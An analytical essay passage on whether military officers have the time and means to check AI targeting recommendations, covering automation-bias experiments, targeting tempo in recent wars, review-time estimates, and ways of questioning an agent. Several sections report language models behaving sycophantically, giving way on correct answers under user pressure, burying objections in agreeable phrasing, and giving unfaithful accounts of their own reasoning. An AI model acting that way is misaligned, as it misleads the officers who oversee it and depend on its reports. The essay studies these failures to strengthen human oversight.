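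Rejecting a machine's correct output can be as dangerous as accepting a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### What more information changed

*Black Box Warfare* varied how much participants could see. According to its abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, "explainable AI" features reduced algorithm aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Shereshevsky makthe stronger claim that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the system and human officers.

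The abstract doesn't define "explainable". An anonymous commenter on Schneier's post described the second experiment's scenarios as including "three points of source data". This is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, the display gave participants some of the evidence behind a target, which is more like a set of citations than a written argument. The comment also suggests that only the second experiment included this information. In that case, the conclusion may rest partly on comparing two experiments, whose participants or scenarios could have differed in other ways.

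The gap could have closed without officers relying more on the system. Suppose officers who see little detail approve 70% of strikes based on analysts' information and 55% of those based on the system's. More detail could close the gap by raising approval of strikes based on the system's information to 70%, which would mean that officers relied more on the system. It could also make officers more sceptical of the analysts, so that they approved only 55% of strikes based on either source.

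Even then, approval rates don't show whether officers understood the recommendations better. The detail might have helped them recognise well-supported targets, or it might have reassured them about every target. The abstract refers to more thoughtful evaluations, which suggests that the researchers measured something besides approval, but neither it nor Shereshevsky's summary describes a test of understanding. An officer can think hard about three pieces of source data without knowing what would have changed the system's recommendation.

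An earlier study of intelligence personnel, Hood's *The Devil You Don't Know* (US National Intelligence University, 2023), suggests that an explanation can improve people's work without informing them. Imagery analysts counted four-door cars in satellite pictures with the help of a supposed AI. One group saw only the AI's count, while the other saw a dense table of statistics for six models, each with its own count, and instructions for choosing the best one. In the sample display, the six counts ranged from 4 to 26.

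The counts of analysts who saw the table were off by an average of 3.9, compared with 6.1 for the others. But these analysts did not stay measurably closer to the AI's count, and the statistics contained no information about the pictures, because Hood had made up the AI's output. He suggests that they worked harder. Perhaps six conflicting estimates made it obvious that they had to count the cars themselves. If so, an army could get the same benefit by telling analysts to count first and look at the AI's answer afterwards.

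The result needs to be replicated, since only 47 of the 75 analysts finished the experiment. In a second experiment, business analysts and editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency looked for errors in text, and again those who saw the table did better. However, Hood reports the same two averages for the number of errors and for how much people thought they had relied on the AI, so at least one pair is probably a mistake. The monograph is also inconsistent about whether the table made people dislike the AI more or less.

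In the second experiment, Hood let half of the participants choose between the table and the bare answer. About two-thirds chose the bare answer, and they did as well as people who saw the table. This might mean having a choice made people more engaged. But 89% of those with a choice finished the task, compared with 45% of those without one, so those who finished in each group may not be comparable.

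None of the experiments at West Point, in Australia or with intelligence analysts used language-model rationales. Neither the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions language-model rationales. Marusich and colleagues tested GPT-4o's explanations only on civilians. Officers might be harder to persuade than civilians because they know how often intelligence is wrong, or easier because a fluent paragraph about antenna masts looks like the reports they normally rely on.

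### How well the results apply to real operations

In an experiment, refusing a strike doesn't leave an enemy headquarters able to direct an attack the next day, and participants don't have to explain the refusal to a superior. Approving a strike has no real consequences either, so it isn't obvious whether the lack of consequences makes people more or less willing to approve one. But participants know that researchers are studying their judgment, which gives them a reason to appear careful. The Israeli participants may therefore have been more reluctant to approve strikes based on the system's information than they would be in a war.

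Volunteers may also differ from the officers who will use these systems. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets Kahn and colleagues contacted completed the survey, which earned them a tiny amount of course credit. Cadets and trainees have not yet spent years in a headquarters, where they might learn to spot weak intelligence or get used to approving it. The Israeli sample is much larger and consists of military personnel, but they too were responding to an imaginary scenario.

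Some of the experiments imposed time pressure. The cadets had seconds to look at each aircraft, and the Australian trainees had to decide before a short clip ended. But the cadets took a median of only 12 minutes to complete the whole survey, so fatigue probably had little effect. An officer on a night shift, by contrast, may have a queue of targets waiting and other duties.

Short exposure is probably the biggest problem, because over-reliance can develop as people get used to a system that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' adviser was wrong about half the time, and they could see its mistakes on the easier questions. A commander whose agent has been right about the last 40 buildings has much less reason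 to look closely at the next one.

The West Point experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias, accepting wrong advice. People can fail to act because a system hasn't alerted them to something. If the command-post agent never mentions that families are sheltering in the cellar, the commander may not think to ask. Kahn and colleagues note that their design couldn't detect such errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

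Even officers who are suspicious of an AI system might approve many more strikes than before if it gives them more targets to consider. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a traditional process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. If officers rejected half of the AI's targets, they would still approve 100 in four days. Officers' orders can also matter more than their own tendency to trust or distrust machines. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and a survey of individual officers wouldn't detect this.

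## How much time do operators have to examine a rationale?

An officer who distrusts a system, or who faces many more targets than before, still needs time to examine each recommendation. Some published figures on recent operations suggest that this time has almost disappeared, though most of them measure how fast software and staff produce targets or plans, and few measure how long anyone spends checking one.

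### Figures on tempo

The best-known figure for Maven comes from Emelia Probasco's 2024 CSET study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. As Kahn and colleagues describe the study, 20 people using Maven performed about as well as the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which needed more than 2,000 support staff. They add that the corps cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. This could be a restatement of the staffing comparison rather than a separate measurement of time, because 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100.

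If the two cells handled similar numbers of targets, people now spend about 1% as many working hours on each target. The comparison doesn't show which work was eliminated. It would be no loss if people stopped copying coordinates from one system to another, but it would be a real loss if a second analyst no longer looked at an image.

Kane and Chaudhry cite a Washington Post figure of about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. They also cite a claim in the book *Project Maven* that the program has accelerated targeting to 5,000 in a single day. That would be about two weeks of strikes at the war's average pace, so the figure may describe how many targets the system can process rather than how many US forces hit.

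A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but individual decisions may have taken longer because many people can review targets at once. Staff had also begun choosing targets before the war, according to Bloomberg's reporting, relayed in NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*.

Statements about "seconds" also need care, because they can describe how fast a tool works rather than how long operators have to examine its output. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools had cut processes that took hours or days down to seconds. He was describing how the tools handle data, and he also said that people would always make the final decision. The Pentagon's Agent Network is meant to offer target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI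 tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*), but a commander could still take an hour to choose between them.

A trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 compared software with a human staff on the same kind of planning problem. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, reports these results:

| | Time to produce courses of action | Rated viable |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Under 1 minute | 97% |
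| Human planners | About 19 minutes | 48% |

"Viable" meant roughly that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the forces available. The article notes that the system came from a single vendor, which had cleaned up the data and translated the written material before the software received the problem, and that the trial was a two-week sprint, far from a full deployment. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution", and experienced planners still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable. The 19 minutes is how long people took to write plans, so the trial provides no estimate of how long they would need to check the machine's plans.

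### The 20-second claim

The most widely repeated figure on review time concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that rated people in Gaza as possible militants. Lavender is not known to have given reasons in prose. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. His sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military rejected the account and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

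In a footnote to a paper on another subject, Kahn and colleagues call the claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. They cite a later Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, so their assessment rests on one newspaper's reporting against another's.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. The twenty-second review could have been a final check after others had done the analysis, or the only check. Commanders who accept a high error rate give their staff little reason to take longer. If that happened here, the short review resulted from the rules, and more time alone would not have changed much.

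### The strike on the Minab school

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the Iranian city of Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that it killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Other counts are somewhat higher. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* cites preliminary findings from early March that attributed the strike to outdated targeting information.

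AI's role is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had identified flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. Officials told Bloomberg that the school stood on land once used by a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and that nobody had corrected its classification as a military site. The school was entered into Maven with other possible targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The Pentagon has not published its findings, and in October sources said it intended to wait until after the November midterm elections at the earliest.

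Other public statements add little. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, said he believed a person had made the decision with AI's help, but he did not claim to have seen the investigation. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from the Iranian agency Mehr News, quotes a senator who had "no reason to believe" that AI was involved in targeting but wanted to know for certain.

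None of these accounts establishes which part of Maven recommended the school, whether a language model was involved, whether anyone saw a written rationale, or how long they spent on it. The Pentagon may not be able to reconstruct all of this. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that when the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

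If the school was on a list drawn up before the war, staff may have had days or weeks to check it. More minutes on the day might not have helped a reviewer who opened the same outdated imagery. The reviewer would have needed to notice the image's date, which takes seconds if the software displays it, and ask for a newer image.

### What a review takes

The time to review one recommendation is roughly

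t = w / r + s × m

where w is the number of words in the rationale, r is reading speed in words a minute, s is the number of sources opened and m is the minutes spent on each. Adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute on average, according to a 2019 review of reading studies by Marc Brysbaert. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word rationale takes 75 seconds. If the reviewer also opens two sources for three minutes each,

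t = 300/240 + 2 × 3 = 7.25 minutes

The three minutes are an assumption, and probably a low one for a signals summary full of abbreviations. Even so, 100 recommendations would take 725 minutes, or about 12 hours of one person's day. Arab News gives the same number for Israel, whose analysts reportedly went from producing 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. The next table extends the sum to the figures from Iran, treating each target or strike as one recommendation:

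| Recommendations a day | Hours of review | People needed, at eight hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 342 (average strikes on Iran) | 41 | 5 |
| 1,000 (targets on the first day) | 121 | 15 |
| 5,000 (the book's claim) | 604 | 76 |

Fifteen reviewers should not be difficult to find among the thousands of people involved in an air campaign, but they would make up three-quarters of a 20-person cell. Whether operators have time to examine a rationale therefore depends heavily on what a headquarters does with the staff that software makes unnecessary.

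Recommendations also arrive unevenly. If 20 come in within an hour, one reviewer needs 145 minutes to review them, and a recommendation that comes in at the end of that hour waits well over an hour for its review. Reviewers are most likely to start skimming during such a backlog.

A reviewer with 20 seconds could read 80 words. The commander could read the 32-word rationale on the invented command-post screen in eight seconds, but the remaining 12 seconds would be too little time to open signals summary 0417. With two minutes in total, the same rationale would leave 112 seconds for everything else, while a 300-word rationale would leave 45. On a busy night, operators may therefore know less about the evidence if a developer lengthens rationales to explain more.

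Seven minutes is rarely too long to spend checking a single target. If an enemy headquarters has a 10% chance of moving in any given hour, a seven-minute check raises the chance of missing it by about one percentage point, while waiting eight hours for a new drone pass raises it by 57 points. The number of other targets waiting will therefore often limit the time for reading a rationale before the target's own deadline does, but that deadline can rule out gathering new evidence.

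### What time pressure does to people

Experiments on time pressure have had mixed results, and they mostly involve civilians and systems that don't write rationales. Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey had people screen X-ray images of luggage, with 4.5 or 9 seconds for each image. Some worked alone and others had an automated aid of high or low reliability. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, and the shorter limit made people perform worse with or without the aid. In the other, the advice came afterwards, and the shorter limit did no measurable harm to people who had the aid. In both experiments, people and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone.

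In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave participants logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for imaginary aliens. The researchers varied the time pressure and whether the AI's suggestion appeared at the start or after participants had given a first answer. Time pressure changed which kinds of assistance were most useful. People who tended to over-rely on the AI also used the assistance differently from those who didn't. The kind of assistance that works in an unhurried trial may therefore not be the best one for officers under time pressure, and the best kind may differ between officers.

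In a 2025 experiment by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The advice made them more accurate overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one. They did not do this more often under time pressure, though with so few participants the study could easily have missed a moderate increase. Time pressure did seem to make the errors worse, because the experts moved further towards the wrong advice.

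The West Point cadets also worked under time pressure, but that study mainly compared them with civilians, so its main result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

These results suggest that people make worse decisions when hurried, but not that they accept whatever a machine recommends. Forming a view before seeing the advice seems to give some protection. An intelligence officer could do this by looking at the courtyard images before the agent's designation appears. This also takes time, and it is practical only if someone has already picked out the relevant images.

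### What people stop checking first

In 1988, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied how people choose between gambles when time is short. People first worked faster and looked at less of the information, concentrating on the parts they thought most important. Under severe pressure, they switched to simpler ways of comparing the options.

Operators who are short of time would probably stop checking a rationale's sources first. Checking them takes six of the seven minutes in the calculation above, and even civilians with no deadline seldom open them. Operators would also be likely to stop looking for what the rationale leaves out, because nothing on the screen prompts them to. Reading the rationale itself would be the last step they dropped, because it is quick and the text is already in front of them. This order is an inference, since no published experiment has tracked it in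 a military headquarters. If it is right, operators under time pressure skip the checks that could expose a wrong designation but still read the rationale, which mostly makes the designation more convincing.

An expert can check a system's warning in seconds. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, declined to report a confirmed attack because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov could judge the warning without the system's reasons because he had a good idea of what a real attack would look like. But quick judgments can also go wrong, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode a correct identification.

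### Who sets the pace

Sometimes the enemy decides how long an operator has. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes an Army report that called Iran's opening attacks on US bases the most intense sustained aerial attack on American forces since the Second World War. A crew defending a base against drones can't read 300 words about each one, so explanations are of little use before the crew fires. The crew has to rely on what testers and trainers established beforehand.

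A headquarters that attacks fixed buildings from a list sets its own pace. It may have good reasons to move fast, such as hitting an enemy before he can disperse or fire back, but it still chooses how many targets to strike on the first day and how many people will review them. Lack of time is therefore a much weaker excuse for a hurried review when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for ten years. Some targets do impose a deadline, such as an enemy headquarters that may move tonight.

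AI decision support systems raise both the pace and the number of decisions, and their recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways's policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*. At a September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), also mentions the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions.

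The warnings apply more to a fast targeting cell than to military staff work in general. US joint doctrine separates deliberate targeting, which prepares strikes in advance, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets that appear too late for that process. The usual cycle for planning air operations takes several days. A logistics officer who receives a supply plan in the morning for a convoy leaving the next day can spend an hour examining it.

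Faster staff work can also create time for judgment. In the Nellis trial, the software finished about 18 minutes before the planners did. A staff could use those minutes to do the seven-minute check twice and still take no longer than before. War on the Rocks argues that officers' work will shift from building an analysis to questioning it, and that headquarters should cut the people who produce information before cutting those with the experience to challenge it.

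Whether operators get more time to examine a rationale depends on how commanders use the time saved. They can use it to think, to plan more strikes or to run a smaller staff, and the last two leave no more time for each recommendation. The work also changes from planning to reviewing. Planners who spend 19 minutes building a plan learn which of its assumptions are weak. A reviewer who receives a finished plan has to find the weak assumptions without having built it, so 18 minutes of review may not replace 18 minutes of planning.

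Slow review can also do harm. An enemy headquarters left alone can direct an attack that kills soldiers or civilians, and supplies that arrive late can lose a battle. Because of these risks, operators have reason to give more time to the decisions where review matters most, instead of giving every decision the same 20 seconds.

### Triage and pauses

Triage by stakes gives each recommendation an amount of review that matches the harm a mistake could do. Suppose that ten of a day's 100 recommendations could kill civilians and the other 90 concern matters such as fuel and routes. If a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each of the ten and only reads the rationale for the rest, the total is

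10 × 30 + 90 × 1.25 = 412.5 minutes

or just under seven hours, compared with 12 hours for checking all 100 in the same way. The most serious cases get four times as much attention. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposes a similar priority, with mandatory human verification for lethal actions, especially where non-combatants are likely to die.

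Sorting actions into shorter and longer reviews is the weak point. If the software sorts by its own assessment of civilian risk, any building marked "no sign of civilian use" gets less attention, including a school misclassified as a military site. Sorting by type of action is safer because every strike on a building then gets the longer review, regardless of the civilian risk stated in the rationale.

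A headquarters can also check a random sample of the lighter pile in full. Opening two sources for nine of the 90 adds 54 minutes, bringing the day's total to just under eight hours. If two of the 90 are wrong, the sample has only about a 19% chance of including at least one of them on a given day, but daily sampling over several weeks would probably reveal a recurring fault.

Reviewers could also spend more time where the model is less confident. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) tested this with a system that was not a language model. Giving people an explanation and more time on low-confidence predictions helped them move away from the wrong ones. This approach doesn't help with mistakes the model makes with high confidence, which an enemy's decoys are likely to cause.

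A mandatory pause prevents an operator from approving a recommendation until a set time has passed. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested a related idea with 199 people, who chose ingredients to make meals healthier with the help of a simulated AI. In one version, the AI's suggestion appeared only after 30 seconds. This and two other designs that made people think for themselves reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an army that chose interfaces by user satisfaction would probably reject those designs.

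The participants who waited could use the 30 seconds to work on the problem, but a commander who has already read the rationale may do nothing during the countdown. A pause is more useful if it comes with a task, such as opening the most recent image and entering its date. Officers would also need a way to skip the pause when under attack, and someone should count how often they do. If most approvals skip it, the headquarters has either set the pause too long or stopped reviewing.

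The simplest measure is to limit how many recommendations one person may approve. At 7.25 minutes each, one person could review 66 in an eight-hour shift. A headquarters that wanted to strike more would have to add reviewers or openly accept a shorter check. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026), asked Congress to require that people have the time and information they need for a real judgment. A limit on approvals would turn that requirement into a number an inspector could check.

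## Can operators learn more by questioning the model before they act?

An officer with seven minutes to review a recommendation can use some of that time to question the agent, as commanders question human advisers. What the officer learns depends on whether the agent responds only with more text or does something that someone can check.

### Asking for reasons and testing for them

An operator who asks "Why did you conclude that this is a command post?" is asking the model about itself. The model generates its reply from the conversation so far, so the reply will tend to agree with the rationale already on the screen. If that rationale omits the influence of an analyst's leading question, the reply may well omit it too.

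The officer could instead have the software rerun the case without imagery report 2280, the same test that can show whether a cited source mattered. *AttriBoT* (2024) calls this method leave-one-out attribution. It can work even when the model's stated reasons are unfaithful, because it compares the agent's output with and without the report and doesn't rely on the agent's explanation.

The officer could also ask for every passage suggesting that the site is not a command post. The model's list may omit the strongest of these passages, but the officer can read each one it includes. If the officer asks for an underlying document, it is best for the software to copy it from the database, because a model that summarises it can introduce errors.

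### How reruns can mislead

An agent's answers can vary from run to run. Suppose it designates the building in all five runs with the imagery report and in three of five runs without it. If the report made no difference, the two runs that didn't designate the building would still both fall in the group without the report 22% of the time, so five runs of each are too few to tell whether the report affects the answer.

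Unanimous answers also prove less than they seem to. If n runs all agree, the chance of a different answer on the next run could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 45% for five runs and 26% for ten. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a study of eleven leading models, Huang and Zhang (2026) note that even 21 matching answers are consistent with a 13% chance of a different answer. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the answers more repeatable, but it can hide how close the decision was. Ten identical designations might all change if someone put the reports in a different order.

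Reruns also need a fresh session, because models tend to stick to an answer already in the conversation. Huang and Zhang tested this with moral questions, using verdicts that a model gave in only a minority of its fresh attempts. With such a verdict already in the conversation, models switched away from it about half as often as they would have if answering afresh, and even less often when the verdict came with reasons. An officer who types "look at this again" below the agent's rationale is therefore not getting an independent second assessment.

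When several reports repeat the same claim, staff may have to remove them together to see an effect. The agent's forty passages form 780 pairs, so testing each pair ten times would take 7,800 runs. Statistical shortcuts such as ContextCite need fewer runs but still require a lot of computation. *Tokengeist* (2026), a study of conversations with agents, found that ContextCite had to process the conversation 64 times for each estimate.

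If staff delete a report from the database, the agent's search may retrieve another passage in its place, so the second run has a new passage as well as a missing one. Staff can avoid this by reusing the passages from the first search and deleting only one. Even then, the test shows only what information the designation depends on, not whether that information is correct. The agent may depend just as heavily on an imagery report that describes the wrong building.

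### Does conversation improve understanding?

Early work on conversational explanations mostly measured whether people liked them. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system that let people ask about a prediction in ordinary language, ran the relevant analysis and replied with the result. In their evaluation, 73% of healthcare workers said they would use it over existing systems to understand a disease prediction model, and 85% of machine-learning professionals found it easier to use. These responses don't measure whether people could tell when a prediction was wrong.

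*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 civilians who judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw a prediction from an AI that was right 70% of the time. This AI was not a language model. Some participants received no explanation. Others could explore explanations on a dashboard, in a scripted chat or in a free conversation with GPT-4. Every explanation tool let them change the applicant's details and rerun the prediction.

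The paper's abstract reports better understanding and higher trust with conversation than with the dashboard, but the statistical tests found no significant difference in either. Participants who had the dashboard or a scripted chat did rate the AI as more understandable and predictable than participants who had no explanation. They also relied on it more when it was wrong:

| | Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | Average time spent |
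|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Conversation with GPT-4 | 11% | 62 minutes |

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and all were less accurate than the AI alone. The GPT-4 group was significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations at naming the details that most influenced the AI. He and colleagues added this group as a follow-up to their registered plan, so the result needs replication.

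The "what if" function could produce a result that people could check, but having it did not protect them. One likely reason is that it tested the AI and not the applicant. Knowing that the prediction would change if the applicant earned less doesn't show whether he will repay the loan. Rerunning the model in the command-post case has the same weakness unless the officer uses the result to decide which document to examine.

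### When the model gives way

Language models often agree with a user even when the user is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. This can make questioning misleading, since an officer's doubts may lead the agent to drop a correct designation. But a challenge can also lead a model to correct a mistake. In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged the answers that versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to maths and medical questions. The models changed to a correct answer in 43.5% of cases and to a wrong one in 14.7%.

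Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Given room for a full reply, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. If replies could be only about a paragraph long, it corrected just 12.3%. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

where a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. A challenge helps if a is below c / (c + k), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B with full replies.

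If these rates held for a system that makes 80 correct and 20 wrong recommendations, asking "Are you sure?" every time would correct about nine wrong ones and make about eleven correct ones wrong. Ignoring switches from one wrong answer to another, the original recommendation would be wrong 44% of the time when the agent changed its answer and 14% when it didn't. The officer shouldn't simply accept the new answer, but could treat a change as a reason to examine the evidence. The real rates for a military agent are unknown, and Lee tested only small models on multiple-choice questions.

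Larger models adopt a user's wrong claim mainly when it is hard to check. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) switched off reasoning in eight current models and had users insist on a wrong answer three times. The models ended up adopting it in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts, but in 29.7% of those about logic puzzles that took many clues to solve. They did so ten times as often on such puzzles they couldn't solve as on those they could. The study also tested two of the models with maximum reasoning, and neither adopted a wrong answer on any reasoning problem.

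More reasoning may not protect the command-post agent as well, because the available reports may not be enough to establish what the building is. Yang and colleagues advise users to state a question without attaching an answer. An analyst who begins with "We think this is a command post" has already pushed the model once toward that answer. Across all the tasks, including personal choices with no right answer, 84% of the cases in which a model ended up endorsing the user's position began right after the first push.

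The wording of a challenge also affects how often a model changes its answer. On Huang and Zhang's moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion than in a matched rerun without that statement. When the user only disputed the answer, the difference was 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was 13 points when the user stated the opposite opinion and 22 when the user disputed the answer. An army that tested its agent with only one kind of challenge could misjudge how easily the agent changes its answers.

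On arithmetic problems, it helped to check whether the model had recalculated after being challenged. Under most of the challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new calculations in 70–91% of its replies, and the large majority of those replies ended with the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without recalculating, and it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite opinion. An officer should therefore give more weight to a reply that contains a new calculation or cites a new passage than to an apology.

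A model may also disagree so politely that the user doesn't notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that, in several languages, models used affirmative phrasing that obscured their objections to false statements. Its study with 300 online workers linked this phrasing to how well the models corrected people's beliefs. If an officer writes "since the building has no civilians in it", the model might begin by agreeing and mention only later that nobody has checked the cellar.

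### Debate and hypothesis-driven support

In AI debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Each model can attack what the other has said, which isn't possible when one model explains both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about little-known scientific developments before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above the 50% that guessing would produce.

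The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that defends one answer. Consultancy is closer to an officer questioning an agent, and it did not improve judges' accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. But the consultant defended each statement in turn, so it argued for the wrong one half the time, far more often than a useful decision-support system should. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate better than consultancy. When a consultant argued against the beliefs of people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

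Persuasive writing can still sway people who judge a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used tactics such as needless jargon, extra length or fallacies. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the tactics may have a smaller effect in ordinary debates.

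In the command post example, one model could argue that the site is a headquarters and another that it is a telephone exchange. The commander would at least see the case for the telephone exchange. Carro and colleagues used debates of six speeches of up to 100 words each, which would take about two and a half minutes to read. However, both models would be arguing from the same retrieved passages, so if the headquarters had moved yesterday and no report mentioned it, neither could reveal the move.

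Miller (2023) proposes in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that decision-support systems stop leading with a recommendation. Instead, the person names a hypothesis, and the system provides evidence for and against it. The system may also rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person controls which to explore. A commander might ask for the evidence on "command post", "relay station" and "telephone exchange" without first learning which the agent favours. This avoids presenting the commander with a persuasive case for one answer and gives them a reason to think of alternatives.

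The evidence for this approach is limited. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found only three studies that had directly applied the framework by late 2024. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared the approach with recommendations and with explanations alone, and found that it reduced under-reliance relative to explanations alone. People who used it focused more on the displayed evidence than on their own background knowledge. This could be a drawback for officers, because background knowledge may be all that prompts them to ask about telephone exchanges.

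He and colleagues also tested a chat inspired by Miller's proposal, which steered people back to the details they had used in their first decision. It didn't improve trust or appropriate reliance, but participants still saw the AI's recommendation, so this was not a full test of the proposal. The approach also wouldn't suit every headquarters, because a staff that must work through hundreds of buildings a day needs something to select the few worth forming a hypothesis about.

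### The FACT programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on conversations in which the system also questions the user. DARPA's *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* (FACT) describes software that tracks both sides' assumptions, assesses the consequences of possible actions and determines when to slow the conversation. Its sample questions include "Have you explored other options?" and "Here are my (the machine's) assumptions; are they valid?"

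The first question can help even if the model's account of its reasoning is unfaithful, because the officer has to supply the answer. The second is riskier because the model lists the assumptions, and an officer who approves all of them may overlook one that isn't listed. If either question appeared with every recommendation, officers would probably learn to click past it.

One FACT team, led by Malihe Alikhani at Northeastern University, runs the BECAREFUL project. Its paper *Better Slow than Sorry* proposes "positive friction" to make users reflect on their goals and think critically about a system's responses. The team has also worked on how a dialogue system can ask for confirmation when it is uncertain or likely to be wrong. This research concerns conversational systems in general. DARPA's page gives no results, and no published FACT trial appears to have measured whether these methods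 help military operators catch wrong recommendations.

### Five questions about the command post

A commander who has the agent's designation and a few minutes might ask or order the following:

| Question or instruction | What the answer could show | What deserves no weight |
|---|---|---|
| "Why is this a command post?" | Claims to check against the reports | The reply as a record of how the agent decided |
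| "Are you sure?" | New evidence or a new calculation | "Yes", or an apology |
| "Run the case ten times with imagery report 2280 and ten times without it." | Whether the designation depends heavily on the report | A single run of each |
| "Search the town's telephone records and show me anything that suggests an exchange." | An alternative that the first search missed | "Nothing found", unless the log shows a search of the right records |
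| "Open the images behind 'no sign of civilian use', with their times." | Whether anyone looked when civilians would have been visible | The model's summary of the images |

Suppose the agent designates the building in eight of ten runs with the imagery report and three of ten without it. If the report made no difference, a drop at least this large would occur only about 3.5% of the time, so the commander has good reason to have an analyst read the report closely. Suppose also that every image was taken between midnight and 4 a.m. The sentence about civilian use then has almost no support, and the commander has discovered this without learning anything about how the model works.

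The request for the images should come first, because it takes a minute and concerns the risk to civilians. The twenty reruns would take longest, because the agent may run a dozen searches in each. Software could run them in parallel before the designation reaches the commander, who would then see "8 of 10 with this report, 3 of 10 without" beside the citation.

### How this compares with questioning an intelligence officer

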